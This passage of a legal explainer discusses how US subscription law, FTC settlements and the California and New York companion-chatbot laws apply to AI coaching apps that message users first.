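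The FTC has a stronger case if the subscription itself is deceptive or hard to cancel. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a federal law on online subscriptions, requires companies to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent before charging and offer a simple way to cancel. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's more detailed "click-to-cancel" rule, but the Act still applies. A free trial that ends in a charge Ines didn't clearly agree to would break it, even if the messages were kind.

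Cases against comparable products fit this pattern. In 2016 the company behind Lumosity, a subscription app with brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle FTC charges. The agency accused it of preying on fears of mental decline, but the legal case rested on the company's unsupported claims. In 2023 the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over charges that it had shared users' health information for advertising after promising to keep it private. Customers of Noom, a weight-loss app with coaching, sued over automatic renewals, and the company settled in 2022 for $56 million plus subscription credits.

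### Companion-chatbot laws and a coach that writes first

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that have a natural-language interface, give adaptive, human-like responses to users' input, and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by showing human-like traits and keeping up a relationship over many interactions. The law exempts customer-service bots and some other products but has no general exemption for health coaches.

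A walking app that only sends notifications probably falls outside the definition, because it doesn't converse with users or keep them company. That argument is weaker if users write evening notes, since the next day's message can answer them. An app like Bloom, whose users could chat with its coach, is much closer to the definition. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a company calling its product a fitness coach would not settle the question.

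New York's law, in force since November 2025, is a better fit for a coach that writes first. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered. A message such as "Dry until six. Fifteen minutes after lunch?" does none of them. "You sounded low on Tuesday. How are you feeling about your dad today?" does the first two, and a reply box would add the third by letting the user continue the conversation.

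If the laws apply, the company needs a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. California requires a clear notice that the system is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, while New York requires a notice at the start and every three hours in a long conversation. California also adds protections for minors and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Neither law regulates messages that use guilt or sales pressure, so both treat the subscription version the same as the other two.
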